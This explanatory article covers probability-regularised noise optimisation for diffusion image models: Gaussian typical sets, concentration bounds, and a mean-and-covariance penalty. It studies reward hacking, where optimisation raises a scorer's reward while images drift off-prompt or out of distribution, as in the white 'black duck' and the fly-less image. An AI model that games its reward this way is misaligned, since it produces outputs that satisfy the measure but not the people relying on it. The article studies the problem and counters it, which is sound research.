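# Probability regularisation against reward over-optimisation in generative models

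## What goes wrong when a generated sample is optimised for reward?

Probability regularisation is a technique for steering a generative model, usually an image model, towards higher-scoring output without pushing it beyond what the model can produce reliably. Diffusion and flow models generate each picture from random numbers. Someone who wants brighter or more attractive pictures can adjust these numbers in small steps to increase the output of a scoring function (the reward), without changing the model. At first the pictures improve, but eventually the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure does not. The picture may lose the subject of its prompt or become something the model would practically never have made from ordinary noise. This failure is usually called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Probability regularisation counters one form of it by penalising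 random numbers that no longer look random.

### From noise to image

The training procedure for a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise (independent draws from the bell curve) to real images in growing amounts until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. At each noise level, the network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images and points in the direction that increases an image's probability density fastest. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) proves that if a noisy image $x$ consists of a clean image scaled by $a$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score at $x$ equals $(a\,m(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, where $m(x)$ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probability given $x$. Following the score is therefore a form of denoising.

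To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and takes $T$ steps to a finished image $x_0$, using the score at every step. A deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE). All its randomness comes from the starting noise, so a given starting vector always leads to the same image, as *B-DENSE* (2026) notes. A stochastic sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, so two runs from the same start end in different images. Lu shows that, with an exact score, both samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, though individual paths differ. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that flow models extend the deterministic approach by learning the velocity that carries noise to data.

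*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) uses one notation for both deterministic and stochastic samplers. The noise vector $z$ contains every random number that the sampler uses. For the deterministic sampler, $z$ is just $x_T$; for the stochastic one, it is $x_T$ together with the noise $z_1, \dots, z_T$ of the individual steps. With the model's weights and the prompt fixed, $z$ determines the image completely, so sampling amounts to evaluating a fixed function $x = M(z)$ at a random point. This function $M$, called the noise-to-sample map, is differentiable because each of its steps is differentiable.

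### What a reward measures

A reward $r(x)$ assigns a number to a generated sample $x$. Some rewards are simple formulas, such as brightness, the average value of all the pixels in an image. Others are neural networks trained to predict human preferences. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare two images made for the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits $r$ so that the gap in reward predicts their choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that image $x_1$ beats image $x_2$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x_1) - r(x_2))})$. If the rewards are equal, each image has a 50% chance of winning, and if one image's reward is higher by 2, its chance is about 88%.

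Reward networks are often inaccurate even on ordinary images. Su and colleagues tested five widely used ones, which matched the human choice on 57% to 67% of the pairs in a common preference dataset. On a test of spatial relations, such as whether A is above or below B, four of the five scored between 48.9% and 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The same four scored above 80% at detecting captions that mention something absent from the image, so their accuracy varies widely by task. The training pairs are probably the cause. Two images for one prompt usually differ in style and artefacts as well as in how well they match the text, so a network can get many of the choices right from appearance alone.

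### Optimising the noise

Noise optimisation searches for a noise vector whose image scores well:

$$\max_z \; r(M(z)), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + \ell\, \nabla_z\, r(M(z)).$$

The search starts from a random Gaussian $z$ with step size $\ell$, and the model's weights stay fixed. Each update generates the image, scores it, and applies the chain rule backwards through the reward and all $T$ steps of the sampler to find how each random number should change. Tang and colleagues used the adaptive optimiser Adam instead of the plain update.

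Tang and colleagues also prove that if the gradient of $r(M(z))$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ as $z$ moves, gradient ascent with any step size below $2/L$ raises the expected reward, unless the gradient is already zero. This guarantee covers only the measured reward, so it holds even while the images deteriorate.

A stochastic sampler gives the optimiser more control over the image than a deterministic one, and so more unintended ways to reach a high reward. If an image consists of $d$ numbers, the optimiser can adjust $d$ numbers with a deterministic sampler and roughly $T \cdot d$ with a stochastic sampler that takes $T$ steps. Tang and colleagues used 50 steps, which gives about fifty times as many numbers to adjust. The best attainable reward is at least as high with the stochastic sampler, because the deterministic sampler corresponds to one setting of the injected noise that the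 optimiser could also choose. Tang and colleagues also found the stochastic version much faster and used it for all their main experiments.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise the average of the same reward over random $z$, so every later image benefits without extra computation. Noise optimisation needs no training but starts afresh for every image. Best-of-N selection, which is simpler than either, draws $N$ images and keeps the one with the highest score. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, estimates that it takes about $N$ times the compute of a single image, and that 1,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning use less total compute than best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts.

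Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, compare best-of-N to an unguided search, which is inefficient when good images are rare, whereas noise optimisation follows the gradient towards them. The difference shows up in the scores that Tang and colleagues report for a learned aesthetic reward on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image model:

| Method | Compute | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds per image | 5.37 |
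| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per image | 6.53 |
| Noise optimisation (with their penalty) | 3 minutes per image | 7.20 |
| DDPO, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | about 56 hours, once | 7.18 |
| AlignProp, fine-tuning by reward gradients | about 12 hours, once | 8.94 |

The fine-tuning scores come from the original papers. All these figures are values of the reward that each method was optimising, so they measure how well the method optimises but can't be used to distinguish a better image from a hacked one. That requires another measure, such as a held-out reward, which is a second scoring function that the optimiser does not use.

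Best-of-N is safer than the other two methods in one respect. Its candidates are all ordinary samples of the base model (the pretrained model before any reward is applied), so it cannot produce an image that ordinary sampling could not, whereas a gradient step can. Selection can still favour images that the scorer overrates, and Bhatnagar cites earlier work that found best-of-N overfitting to its scorer in this way.

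### A ring and a duck

Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with two examples. In the first, a small diffusion model generates points in the plane, spread evenly over a ring with inner radius 0.8 and outer radius 1.2. The reward is $-(x_1 - 1.4)^2 - (x_2 - 1.4)^2$, which is highest at (1.4, 1.4), about 1.98 from the centre and well outside the ring. The highest reward on the ring is about −0.61, on the outer edge near (0.85, 0.85). After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

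An ideal sampler, with an exact score and infinitely fine steps, would map every noise vector to a point on the ring, so optimising the noise could not push a sample off it. At the edge, changing the noise would no longer move the sample outward, and the reward would stop rising. Samples off the ring therefore indicate error in the trained network. Tang and colleagues attribute this error to the optimiser moving $z$ into regions where Gaussian noise almost never falls, because a network trained on Gaussian noise can be badly wrong there.

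The second example uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and brightness as the reward. A black duck in a bright picture would satisfy both. At around step 20 the duck looked more blue than black, and after 50 steps it was white. Tang and colleagues also tracked an estimate of how probable the current $z$ would be as Gaussian noise, which fell to nearly zero by about step 20, as the duck changed colour. When they optimised the aesthetic reward for the same prompt, the estimate fell much less and the duck was less at risk. They attribute this to the aesthetic reward, which gives broken images lower scores. Brightness does not, and they chose it because it contradicts the prompt. The example therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often a typical reward would cause it.

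A point off the ring is out-of-distribution because the base model would almost never produce it. A white duck is out-of-distribution only given the prompt "black duck", since Stable Diffusion will draw a white duck when asked for one. For image models, then, the base distribution has to mean the distribution of images for the given prompt, and a sample can fall outside it while still looking like a normal picture.

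Learned rewards can be over-optimised too. Zhai and colleagues ran the noise optimiser from Tang's group with the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic reward, and got a high-scoring image with no fly in it. Their explanation is that reward models learn to score the kind of images that generators ordinarily make. Outside that range the scores become unreliable, and an optimiser that follows the gradient of the score will tend to find images whose scores are too high.

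### Two kinds of reward hacking

Tang and colleagues separate two failures that often go under one name. In the first, some ordinary samples score higher than they deserve, and optimisation favours them. The results are hard to tell apart from the base model's usual output. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimised samples leave the base distribution, as they did with the ring.

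The two failures need different remedies. A shortcut is a fault in the reward, so a better reward might fix it. Keeping samples ordinary does not fix it, because the overrated samples are already ordinary. Penalties on the noise vector, including the one that Tang's group add to the noise optimisation problem, target only the second failure.

In a real fine-tuning run, it can be hard to tell whether a model has found a shortcut among ordinary images or started to drift away from them. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models that collapse to a few styles and colours under rewards for human preference, and that drop or simplify the background under rewards that a program can check. A plain background could be either kind of failure. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) attributes such failures to drift, in which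 training moves the model away from its starting point and into regions where the reward has exploitable weaknesses.

In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a four-step generator. The two target rewards, aesthetics and small file size, went up, while a held-out reward for matching the prompt went down and the images became more alike. A falling held-out reward is good evidence of over-optimisation, but it doesn't show which of the two failures occurred.

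### Staying close to the base model

The standard safeguard in fine-tuning is to charge a price for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples $x$ drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two coincide, grows as $p$ favours samples that are rare under $q$, and is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a region where $q$ has none. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. The KL-regularised objective subtracts this divergence, times a constant $\alpha > 0$, from the expected reward, and its solution has a closed form:

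$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution $p^*$, called the reward-tilted distribution, is the base distribution reweighted in favour of high reward. Lu proves this in one line. For any $p$, the objective equals $\alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is largest at $p = p^*$ because a KL divergence is never negative.

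If two samples are equally probable under the base model but differ in reward by $\alpha$, the odds under $p^*$ are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the one with the higher reward. A large $\alpha$ barely changes the base distribution, while a small $\alpha$ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring samples that the base model can produce. However high the reward, $p^*$ is zero wherever $p_{\text{base}}$ is zero, so on the ring the tilted distribution concentrates towards the outer edge near (0.85, 0.85) but never crosses it.

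Tilting the model's distribution towards high reward does not remove shortcuts, because an ordinary sample with an inflated reward gains weight like any other high-reward sample. Evidence from fine-tuning is consistent with this. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards.

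Some methods, including that of Shin and colleagues, train a sampler for $p^*$. Noise optimisation cannot use the formula directly, because it produces one image and the KL divergence compares distributions. Treated as a distribution, a single image puts all its probability on one point, and the divergence of a point from any smooth density is infinite, however ordinary the image is. A penalty for noise optimisation must therefore measure how plausible a single vector $z$ is as a random draw.

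## Where do samples lie in a high-dimensional space?

The obvious measure of plausibility is probability density. If $z$ consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, its density is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\|z\|^2/2}, \qquad \|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2}.$$

In high dimensions, as Tang and colleagues point out, it is nearly impossible to draw a Gaussian vector near zero, even though the density is highest there. The density depends only on the norm $\|z\|$, the length of the vector, and by this measure the zero vector would be the most plausible noise.

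### Density and volume

Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a region also depends on how large the region is. Take the thin shell of vectors whose norm lies between $r$ and $r + dr$. The surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the volume of the shell is proportional to $r^{d-1}\,dr$. Multiplying this by the density gives the distribution of the norm, which statisticians call the chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom:

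$$f(r) = \frac{r^{d-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}}{2^{d/2-1}\,\Gamma(d/2)}.$$

The denominator, which contains the gamma function $\Gamma$ (an extension of the factorial), makes the probabilities add up to one. For $d = 1$ the volume factor $r^{d-1}$ is constant, and the most common norm is zero. For larger $d$ the factor is zero at the centre and grows steeply, so the density rises until the decay of the exponential outweighs this growth.

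Setting the derivative of $\log f(r) = (d-1)\log r - r^2/2 + \text{const}$ to zero puts the peak at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. The second derivative there is $-2$ for every $d$ above 1, which matches a bell curve with variance 1/2. So the peak moves outwards as the dimension grows, but its width stays the same. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) gives the exact mean, $\sqrt{2}\,\Gamma((d+1)/2)/\Gamma(d/2)$, and shows that the standard deviation tends to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71.

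| Dimension $d$ | Average norm | Standard deviation | Probability of a norm below $\tfrac12\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 100 | 9.98 | 0.71 | about $10^{-15}$ |
| 16,384 | 128.00 | 0.71 | below $10^{-2263}$ |

The last row applies to Stable Diffusion v1.5. This model generates a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a separate network decodes into pixels. For a 512 × 512 pixel picture, the latent has 4 channels of 64 × 64 numbers, so the starting noise has $d = 4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ entries. The norm of this noise is almost always within 2 or 3 of 128.

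If a thin shell at radius 128 is scaled down to half its size, it lies at radius 64. The density there is higher by a factor of $e^{6144}$, or about $10^{2668}$, but the shell's volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{16384}$, or about $10^{4932}$. The smaller shell therefore holds about $10^{2264}$ times less probability.

The zero vector is a more extreme case. Its log density exceeds that of a vector $z$ by $\|z\|^2/2$, which for a typical draw is about $d/2 = 8{,}192$ nats. (A gap of one nat in log density is a factor of $e$ in density.) The log density of random draws has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, about 90.5 nats, so the zero vector lies about 90 standard deviations above the average. A small ball around zero holds more probability than a ball of the same size anywhere else, but there is so much more volume near radius 128 that nearly every draw lands there.

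### How far the norm can stray

The squared norm is a sum of $d$ independent terms $z_i^2$, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so its mean is $d$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d}$. For Stable Diffusion, the mean is 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181, or about 1% of the mean. This relative spread shrinks as $d$ grows because large and small entries average out.

A concentration inequality turns this into a guarantee. Seo and colleagues use a standard one for the squared norm, valid for any $x > 0$:

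$$\Pr\!\left[\|z\|^2 \ge d + 2\sqrt{dx} + 2x\right] \le e^{-x}, \qquad \Pr\!\left[\|z\|^2 \le d - 2\sqrt{dx}\right] \le e^{-x}.$$

With $d = 16{,}384$ and $x = 10$, the bound implies that fewer than one draw in 10,000 has a norm outside the range from 124.8 to 131.2. The true figure is nearer six in a million, because the range extends about 4.5 standard deviations either side of the mean.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show where the exponential comes from in the case of short vectors. They start from Markov's inequality, by which a positive random quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. They apply it to $e^{-\lambda\|z\|^2}$, which is large exactly when the norm is small. Because the entries are independent, the mean of this quantity is a product of $d$ equal factors, so that

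$$\Pr\!\left[\|z\|^2 \le a\right] \le e^{\lambda a}\,(1 + 2\lambda)^{-d/2} \qquad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

The last step is to choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the bound. For vectors of at most half the usual length, $a = d/4$, so the best $\lambda$ is $3/2$ and the bound is roughly $0.53^{d/2}$. Zhou and colleagues give a looser but simpler bound, $e^{-9d/64}$, which is about $10^{-1000}$ for Stable Diffusion. Under either bound, the probability falls exponentially with the dimension.

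The effect is stronger for longer noise vectors. In Stable Diffusion, a 50-step stochastic sampler uses 51 noise vectors, which contain 835,584 numbers in total. Their joint norm is about 914, and its standard deviation is still 0.71. Seo and colleagues work with video models that predict what a robot's or car's cameras will see next, and the driving model's noise has about a million dimensions.

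### The typical set

Information theory has a name for the region where the draws actually fall. The typical set of a distribution consists of the outcomes whose log density is close to its expected value. Seo and colleagues define it for Gaussian noise with a tolerance $\delta$ per entry:

$$\mathcal{T}_\delta = \left\{ z : \left| -\tfrac{1}{d}\log p(z) - h \right| \le \delta \right\}, \qquad h = \tfrac12 \log(2\pi e) \approx 1.42.$$

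The constant $h$ is the entropy of a single standard Gaussian number, the expected value of its negative log density. A vector can fall outside the set because its density is too low or too high. The zero vector falls outside because its density is too high.

For a Gaussian the definition reduces to a condition on the norm. Taking the logarithm of $p(z)$ gives $-\tfrac1d \log p(z) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \|z\|^2/(2d)$, and subtracting $h$ leaves

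$$\frac12\left|\frac{\|z\|^2}{d} - 1\right| \le \delta.$$

The typical set is a shell around radius $\sqrt{d}$. For Stable Diffusion, a tolerance of $\delta = 0.02$ gives norms from 125.4 to 130.5 and covers about 99.97% of draws. For any fixed tolerance, coverage tends to 100% as $d$ grows.

A straight line between two ordinary noise vectors leaves this shell. The midpoint of two independent draws has entries with variance 1/2, so for Stable Diffusion its norm is about 90.5, more than 50 standard deviations below the typical norm. Its log density is about 4,096 nats higher than that of either endpoint. Averaging two noise vectors therefore gives the model the kind of input that random sampling almost never produces.

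Shubham, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) faced a related problem in *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space*, where they moved through the noise space of a face generator to make a person look older or younger. Earlier work had moved along a straight line, which can lead into regions where the generator has had little training. Shubham and colleagues required each new vector to satisfy $\tfrac12\,|d - \|z\|^2| \le \epsilon$, which defines the same shell but sets the tolerance for the whole vector instead of per entry. If a step left the shell, they ended the attempt with a large negative reward. Their generator was a generative adversarial network, an older design than diffusion, but it was also trained on Gaussian vectors drawn almost entirely from the typical set.

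### Vectors on the shell that are not random

A vector needs a norm near $\sqrt{d}$ to look like Gaussian noise, but that is not enough. The vector of 16,384 ones has a norm of exactly $\sqrt{d} = 128$, and its log density equals the expected value, so it belongs to $\mathcal{T}_\delta$ however small the tolerance. It is clearly not noise, though, because its entries average 1. Across random draws, the average entry has mean zero and standard deviation 1/128, so an average of 1 is 128 standard deviations away.

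An optimiser could also make much smaller distortions that a check of the norm would not detect. Adding 0.1 to every entry of an ordinary draw raises the norm from 128 to about 128.6, an increase of less than one standard deviation, but it moves the average entry nearly 13 standard deviations from zero.

The density does not distinguish these patterns from typical noise, because it is the same at every point of a sphere around zero. The vector of ones has the same density as any other vector of norm 128. It is atypical because it belongs to a class that random draws almost never enter, such as the vectors with an average entry above 0.1. Seo and colleagues therefore describe typical noise by a collection of statistics, including the norm, which should all be close to their expected values.

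Zhou and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the others, in which any region that holds at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the probability is $\varepsilon$-typical. The shell qualifies, and so does the part of the shell where the average entry is also close to zero. If each of $k$ checks wrongly rejects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random draws, the vectors that pass all of them still hold at least $1 - k\varepsilon$ of the probability. Further checks can therefore exclude structured vectors while rejecting little genuine noise. But no vector is atypical in itself under this definition, since one could draw a typical region to include or exclude any given point. Someone has to choose which statistics to check, and the penalties in the next two sections differ mainly in that choice.

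### What atypical noise does to the image

Training minimises a diffusion network's average error over random draws of noise. Errors in a region that the draws never reach don't affect this average, however large they are. For a latent of Stable Diffusion's size, the concentration inequality implies that a trillion draws would, with 99% probability, all have norms between 122 and 134. The network might still extrapolate sensibly to a vector of norm 60, but training does not ensure this. The same is true of a vector with a typical norm but a pattern that random noise never has.

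Tang and colleagues tested this directly on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck". They generated one image from an ordinary Gaussian draw and others from noise vectors that they had built by hand:

- The ordinary draw gave a normal picture.
- A vector of zeros gave a picture with nothing discernible in it.
- A vector made by drawing a quarter of the entries at random and repeating that block four times, $z = [z_0, z_0, z_0, z_0]$, gave a poor picture.

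Their estimate of each vector's probability as Gaussian noise was reasonably high for the ordinary draw, low for the repeated block and near zero for the vector of zeros.

The repeated block is the more informative failure because its norm is typical. The norm of $z$ is twice that of $z_0$, so its average is still very close to $\sqrt{d}$, though its standard deviation is 1.4 instead of 0.7. Most such vectors would pass a reasonable check on the norm. Each quarter is also Gaussian noise when taken alone, but the four quarters are identical when they should be independent.

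These are single pictures for one prompt, so they show that atypical noise can ruin an image but not how often it does. Seo and colleagues illustrate the same effect in video. In their example, noise that had high density but lay outside the typical set made people blurry or turned them into vehicles.

Tang and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the network. The pictures alone do not establish this, because even a perfect sampler could turn atypical noise into a bad image. If images followed a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the exact deterministic sampler would be $M(z) = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$. It would map the zero vector to $\mu$, the average of all images. For photographs, that average would be close to a featureless blur, so the sampler would produce a bad image without any network error.

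The ring from the previous section is better evidence for network error, because an exact sampler could not leave the ring. When Tang and colleagues coloured the ring samples by their estimate, points on the ring had high values and points that had drifted off it had values near zero. So atypical noise and network error went together, at least in that case. The distinction matters little when choosing a remedy, since keeping the noise typical guards against both causes.

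### Why penalising low density makes matters worse

It might seem natural to keep the noise plausible by adding its log density to the reward, with a weight $\gamma > 0$:

$$\max_z \; r(M(z)) + \gamma \log p(z) \;=\; \max_z \; r(M(z)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|z\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

The gradient of the added term is $-\gamma z$, which points towards the zero vector from every point in the space. The penalty on an ordinary draw, which needs no correction, is $8{,}192\,\gamma$ larger than the penalty on the zero vector. If the reward is flat, each gradient step of size $\ell$ multiplies $z$ by $1 - \ell\gamma$. With $\ell = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, the norm falls from 128 to 64 in 69 steps, and $z$ keeps moving towards the zero vector, for which Stable Diffusion produced nothing discernible.

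When the reward is not flat, the search settles where the two gradients cancel, at $\gamma z = \nabla_z\, r(M(z))$. The norm of $z$ there is the norm of the reward's gradient divided by $\gamma$. This need not equal 128, and a value of $\gamma$ that gives the right norm for one prompt would generally give a different norm for another.

Zhou and colleagues analyse the underlying mistake in a different setting, where the goal is to make pictures that reveal what a unit inside a vision network responds to. One common approach is to optimise a picture for a strong response while penalising unnatural features. They prove that maximising a score $u(x)$ minus a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ finds the mode, or densest point, of the distribution proportional to $e^{u(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. Even when that distribution is reasonable, its mode can be quite unlike its samples, and they give the standard Gaussian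 as an example.

The same result applies to noise optimisation. With $\gamma = \alpha$, optimising the objective above finds the mode of the distribution proportional to $p(z)\,e^{r(M(z))/\alpha}$. Drawing noise from this distribution and passing it through $M$ gives samples from the reward-tilted distribution, the ideal solution of the KL-regularised problem. The problem therefore comes from taking the distribution's densest point instead of a random draw. If the reward is constant, the tilted distribution is the base distribution and random draws give ordinary images, but the optimiser still returns the zero vector.

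An imperfect optimiser has the same problem. Suppose that it always stops within half the typical radius of the Gaussian mode, which for Stable Diffusion means within 64 of zero. By Zhou and colleagues' bound, the total variation distance between its output and true Gaussian noise is then at least $1 - 10^{-1000}$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. To cover much of the typical set, the optimiser's random errors would have to be about as large as $\sqrt{d}$, which would make it more like a sampler than an optimiser. This calculation is for a plain Gaussian. A reward moves the mode, and could in principle move it onto the shell, so the result shows that the mode can be unrepresentative, not that it always is.

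Replacing the density of the vector with the density of its norm removes the pull towards zero. The logarithm of $f(r)$ contains the volume term $(d-1)\log r$, whose gradient pushes outwards with strength $(d-1)/r$, and the term $-r^2/2$, whose gradient pulls inwards with strength $r$. The two gradients balance at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, which for Stable Diffusion is within 0.01 of 128, and vectors of any other length are moved towards this norm.

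## How does probability regularisation work?

A check on the norm alone would accept patterns such as the vector of ones, so Tang and colleagues check the mean and covariance of the noise. Their method, Probability-Regularized Noise Optimization (PRNO), converts each statistic into an upper bound on the probability that genuine noise would deviate as much, and penalises noise for which this bound is small.

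### Mean and covariance from a single vector

Covariance describes how numbers vary together over many draws, and noise optimisation has only one vector $z$. Tang and colleagues get round this by cutting the $n$ entries of $z$ into $m$ subvectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of dimension $k$, so that $n = mk$. If $z$ is Gaussian noise, the subvectors are $m$ independent draws from a $k$-dimensional standard Gaussian, which has mean zero and the identity matrix $I_k$ as its covariance. Two statistics measure the departure from these values:

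$$M_1(z) = \left\| \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m v_i \right\|, \qquad M_2(z) = \left\| \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m v_i v_i^\top - I_k \right\|.$$

The second norm is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With $k = 2$, the subvectors are pairs, and the averaged matrix contains the mean square of the first entries, the mean square of the second entries and the mean product of the two. $M_2$ is large if the entries are too big or too small, or if the two entries in a pair tend to rise and fall together.

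### From a statistic to a probability

Both statistics are small for genuine noise but never exactly zero, so the penalty needs to know how much deviation is normal. Tang and colleagues take two concentration inequalities from a textbook by Martin Wainwright. For Gaussian noise, the probability that $M_1$ exceeds a value $M$ is at most $p_1(M)$, and the probability that $M_2$ exceeds $M$ is at most $p_2(M)$, where

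$$p_1(M) = \min\left\{2\,e^{-mM^2/(2k)},\; 1\right\},$$

$$p_2(M) = \min\left\{2\,e^{-m\delta^2/2},\; 1\right\}, \qquad \delta = \max\left\{\sqrt{1+M} - 1 - \sqrt{k/m},\; 0\right\}.$$

The first bound is easy to check for pairs. Each entry of the average pair has variance $1/m$, so $m M_1^2$ is a sum of two squared standard Gaussians. The probability that such a sum exceeds $x$ is exactly $e^{-x/2}$, so the true probability is $e^{-mM^2/2}$. The bound has only half this exponent, so it is valid but conservative. When $p_1$ is below 1, the true probability is $(p_1/2)^2$.

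The second bound comes from the singular values of the $m \times k$ matrix whose rows are the subvectors divided by $\sqrt m$. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions. For Gaussian noise, they all lie within $\delta + \sqrt{k/m}$ of 1, except with probability at most $2e^{-m\delta^2/2}$. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix, so $M_2$ is then at most $(1 + \delta + \sqrt{k/m})^2 - 1$. Setting this equal to $M$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the formula. The term $\sqrt{k/m}$ accounts for the error in estimating a covariance from a finite number of subvectors.

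The preprint by Tang and colleagues has "max" where the formulas above have the outer "min". *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025), which proposes a rival penalty, also has "max". This must be a mistake, because with "max" neither bound could fall below 1, whereas Tang and colleagues report values near zero for bad noise. The bounds would also be constant for large deviations, so the penalty would stop correcting the noise where correction is needed.

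### A worked example

A 50-step stochastic sampler for Stable Diffusion v1.5 adds 50 noise vectors of 16,384 entries each. Excluding the starting noise, this gives $n = 819{,}200$ entries, or $m = 409{,}600$ pairs with $k = 2$.

Suppose an optimiser adds 0.01 to every entry, so that the average pair is (0.01, 0.01). Then $M_1^2 = 0.0002$, the exponent is $409{,}600 \times 0.0002 / 4 = 20.48$, and $p_1 = 2e^{-20.48}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$. The exact probability is about $1.6 \times 10^{-18}$. Because each entry varies by about 1 from draw to draw, the shift can't be noticed in a single entry, but it is clear over all 819,200 entries.

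The zero vector has the expected mean of zero, so $M_1 = 0$ and $p_1 = 1$. But its averaged matrix is also zero, so $M_2$ is the norm of $-I_2$, which is 1. Then $\delta = \sqrt2 - 1 - 0.0022 = 0.412$, and $\log p_2$ is about $-34{,}800$.

| Noise | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $\log p_1$ | $\log p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | about 0.002 | about 0.003 | −0.125 on average | almost always 0 |
| Every entry raised by 0.01 | 0.014 | about 0.003 | −19.8 | almost always 0 |
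| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | −34,800 |
| All ones | 1.41 | 1 | −204,800 | −34,800 |

Because of the cap at 1, the penalty leaves ordinary noise mostly unchanged. Three quarters of random draws have $p_1 = 1$, where the logarithm and its gradient are both zero. The covariance test has no effect until $M_2$ reaches about 0.0081, two and a half times its average for genuine noise. Unlike a density penalty, which pulls every vector towards zero, this one does not pull vectors towards any particular point within the region it accepts.

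Outside that region, the gradient of $\log p_1$ with respect to each subvector is $-\bar v/k$, where $\bar v$ is the average subvector. In the example, this lowers every entry by 0.005 times the step size. The average moves back towards zero, but the differences between entries, which contain most of what distinguishes one image from another, don't change.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

A single way of cutting up the vector only compares entries that happen to share a subvector. Gaussian noise is equally probable in any order, so Tang and colleagues also shuffle the entries and repeat the tests. Write $g(z) = \log p_1(M_1(z)) + \log p_2(M_2(z))$ for the sum of the two log bounds with the entries in their given order. If $\Pi$ is a random permutation, the regularised problem is

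$$\max_z \; r(M(z)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\Pi[g(\Pi z)].$$

Here $M(z)$ is still the noise-to-sample map, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two statistics. Tang and colleagues estimate the expectation by averaging over 100 permutations, which they redraw at every optimisation step.

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the reward must rise to justify a given departure from typical noise. Tang and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ for brightness and darkness, and $\gamma = 0.1$ for rewards trained on human preferences, which are less prone to push samples out of distribution. Even at $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalty for shifting every entry of the noise by 0.01 would cancel about 2.0 points of aesthetic score, more than the 1.8 points that their method gained in three minutes.

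To diagnose a vector, as opposed to correcting it, they use a separate indicator, which takes the smallest bound over $q = 100$ random permutations:

$$P(z) = \min_{i = 1, \dots, q}\; \min\left\{p_1(M_1(\Pi_i z)),\; p_2(M_2(\Pi_i z))\right\}.$$

This is the estimate that fell to nearly zero as the black duck changed colour. The penalty uses the average because the average is smoother to optimise than the minimum.

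### What shuffling removes

The shuffling has a serious side effect. Write $f(z) = \mathbb{E}_\Pi[g(\Pi z)]$ for the average of $g$ over all permutations. Now rearrange $z$ by any fixed permutation $\sigma$:

$$f(\sigma z) = \mathbb{E}_\Pi[g(\Pi \sigma z)] = \mathbb{E}_\Pi[g(\Pi z)] = f(z).$$

The middle step holds because a random shuffle after a fixed rearrangement is still a random shuffle. The averaged penalty therefore depends only on which values occur in $z$, not in what order.

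Sorting the entries of an ordinary draw from smallest to largest gives a smooth ramp, which Gaussian sampling would almost never produce, but the penalty stays the same. Sampling 100 permutations does not distinguish the two vectors, because the sampled penalty and the indicator $P(z)$ vary slightly from one set of permutations to the next in the same way for both.

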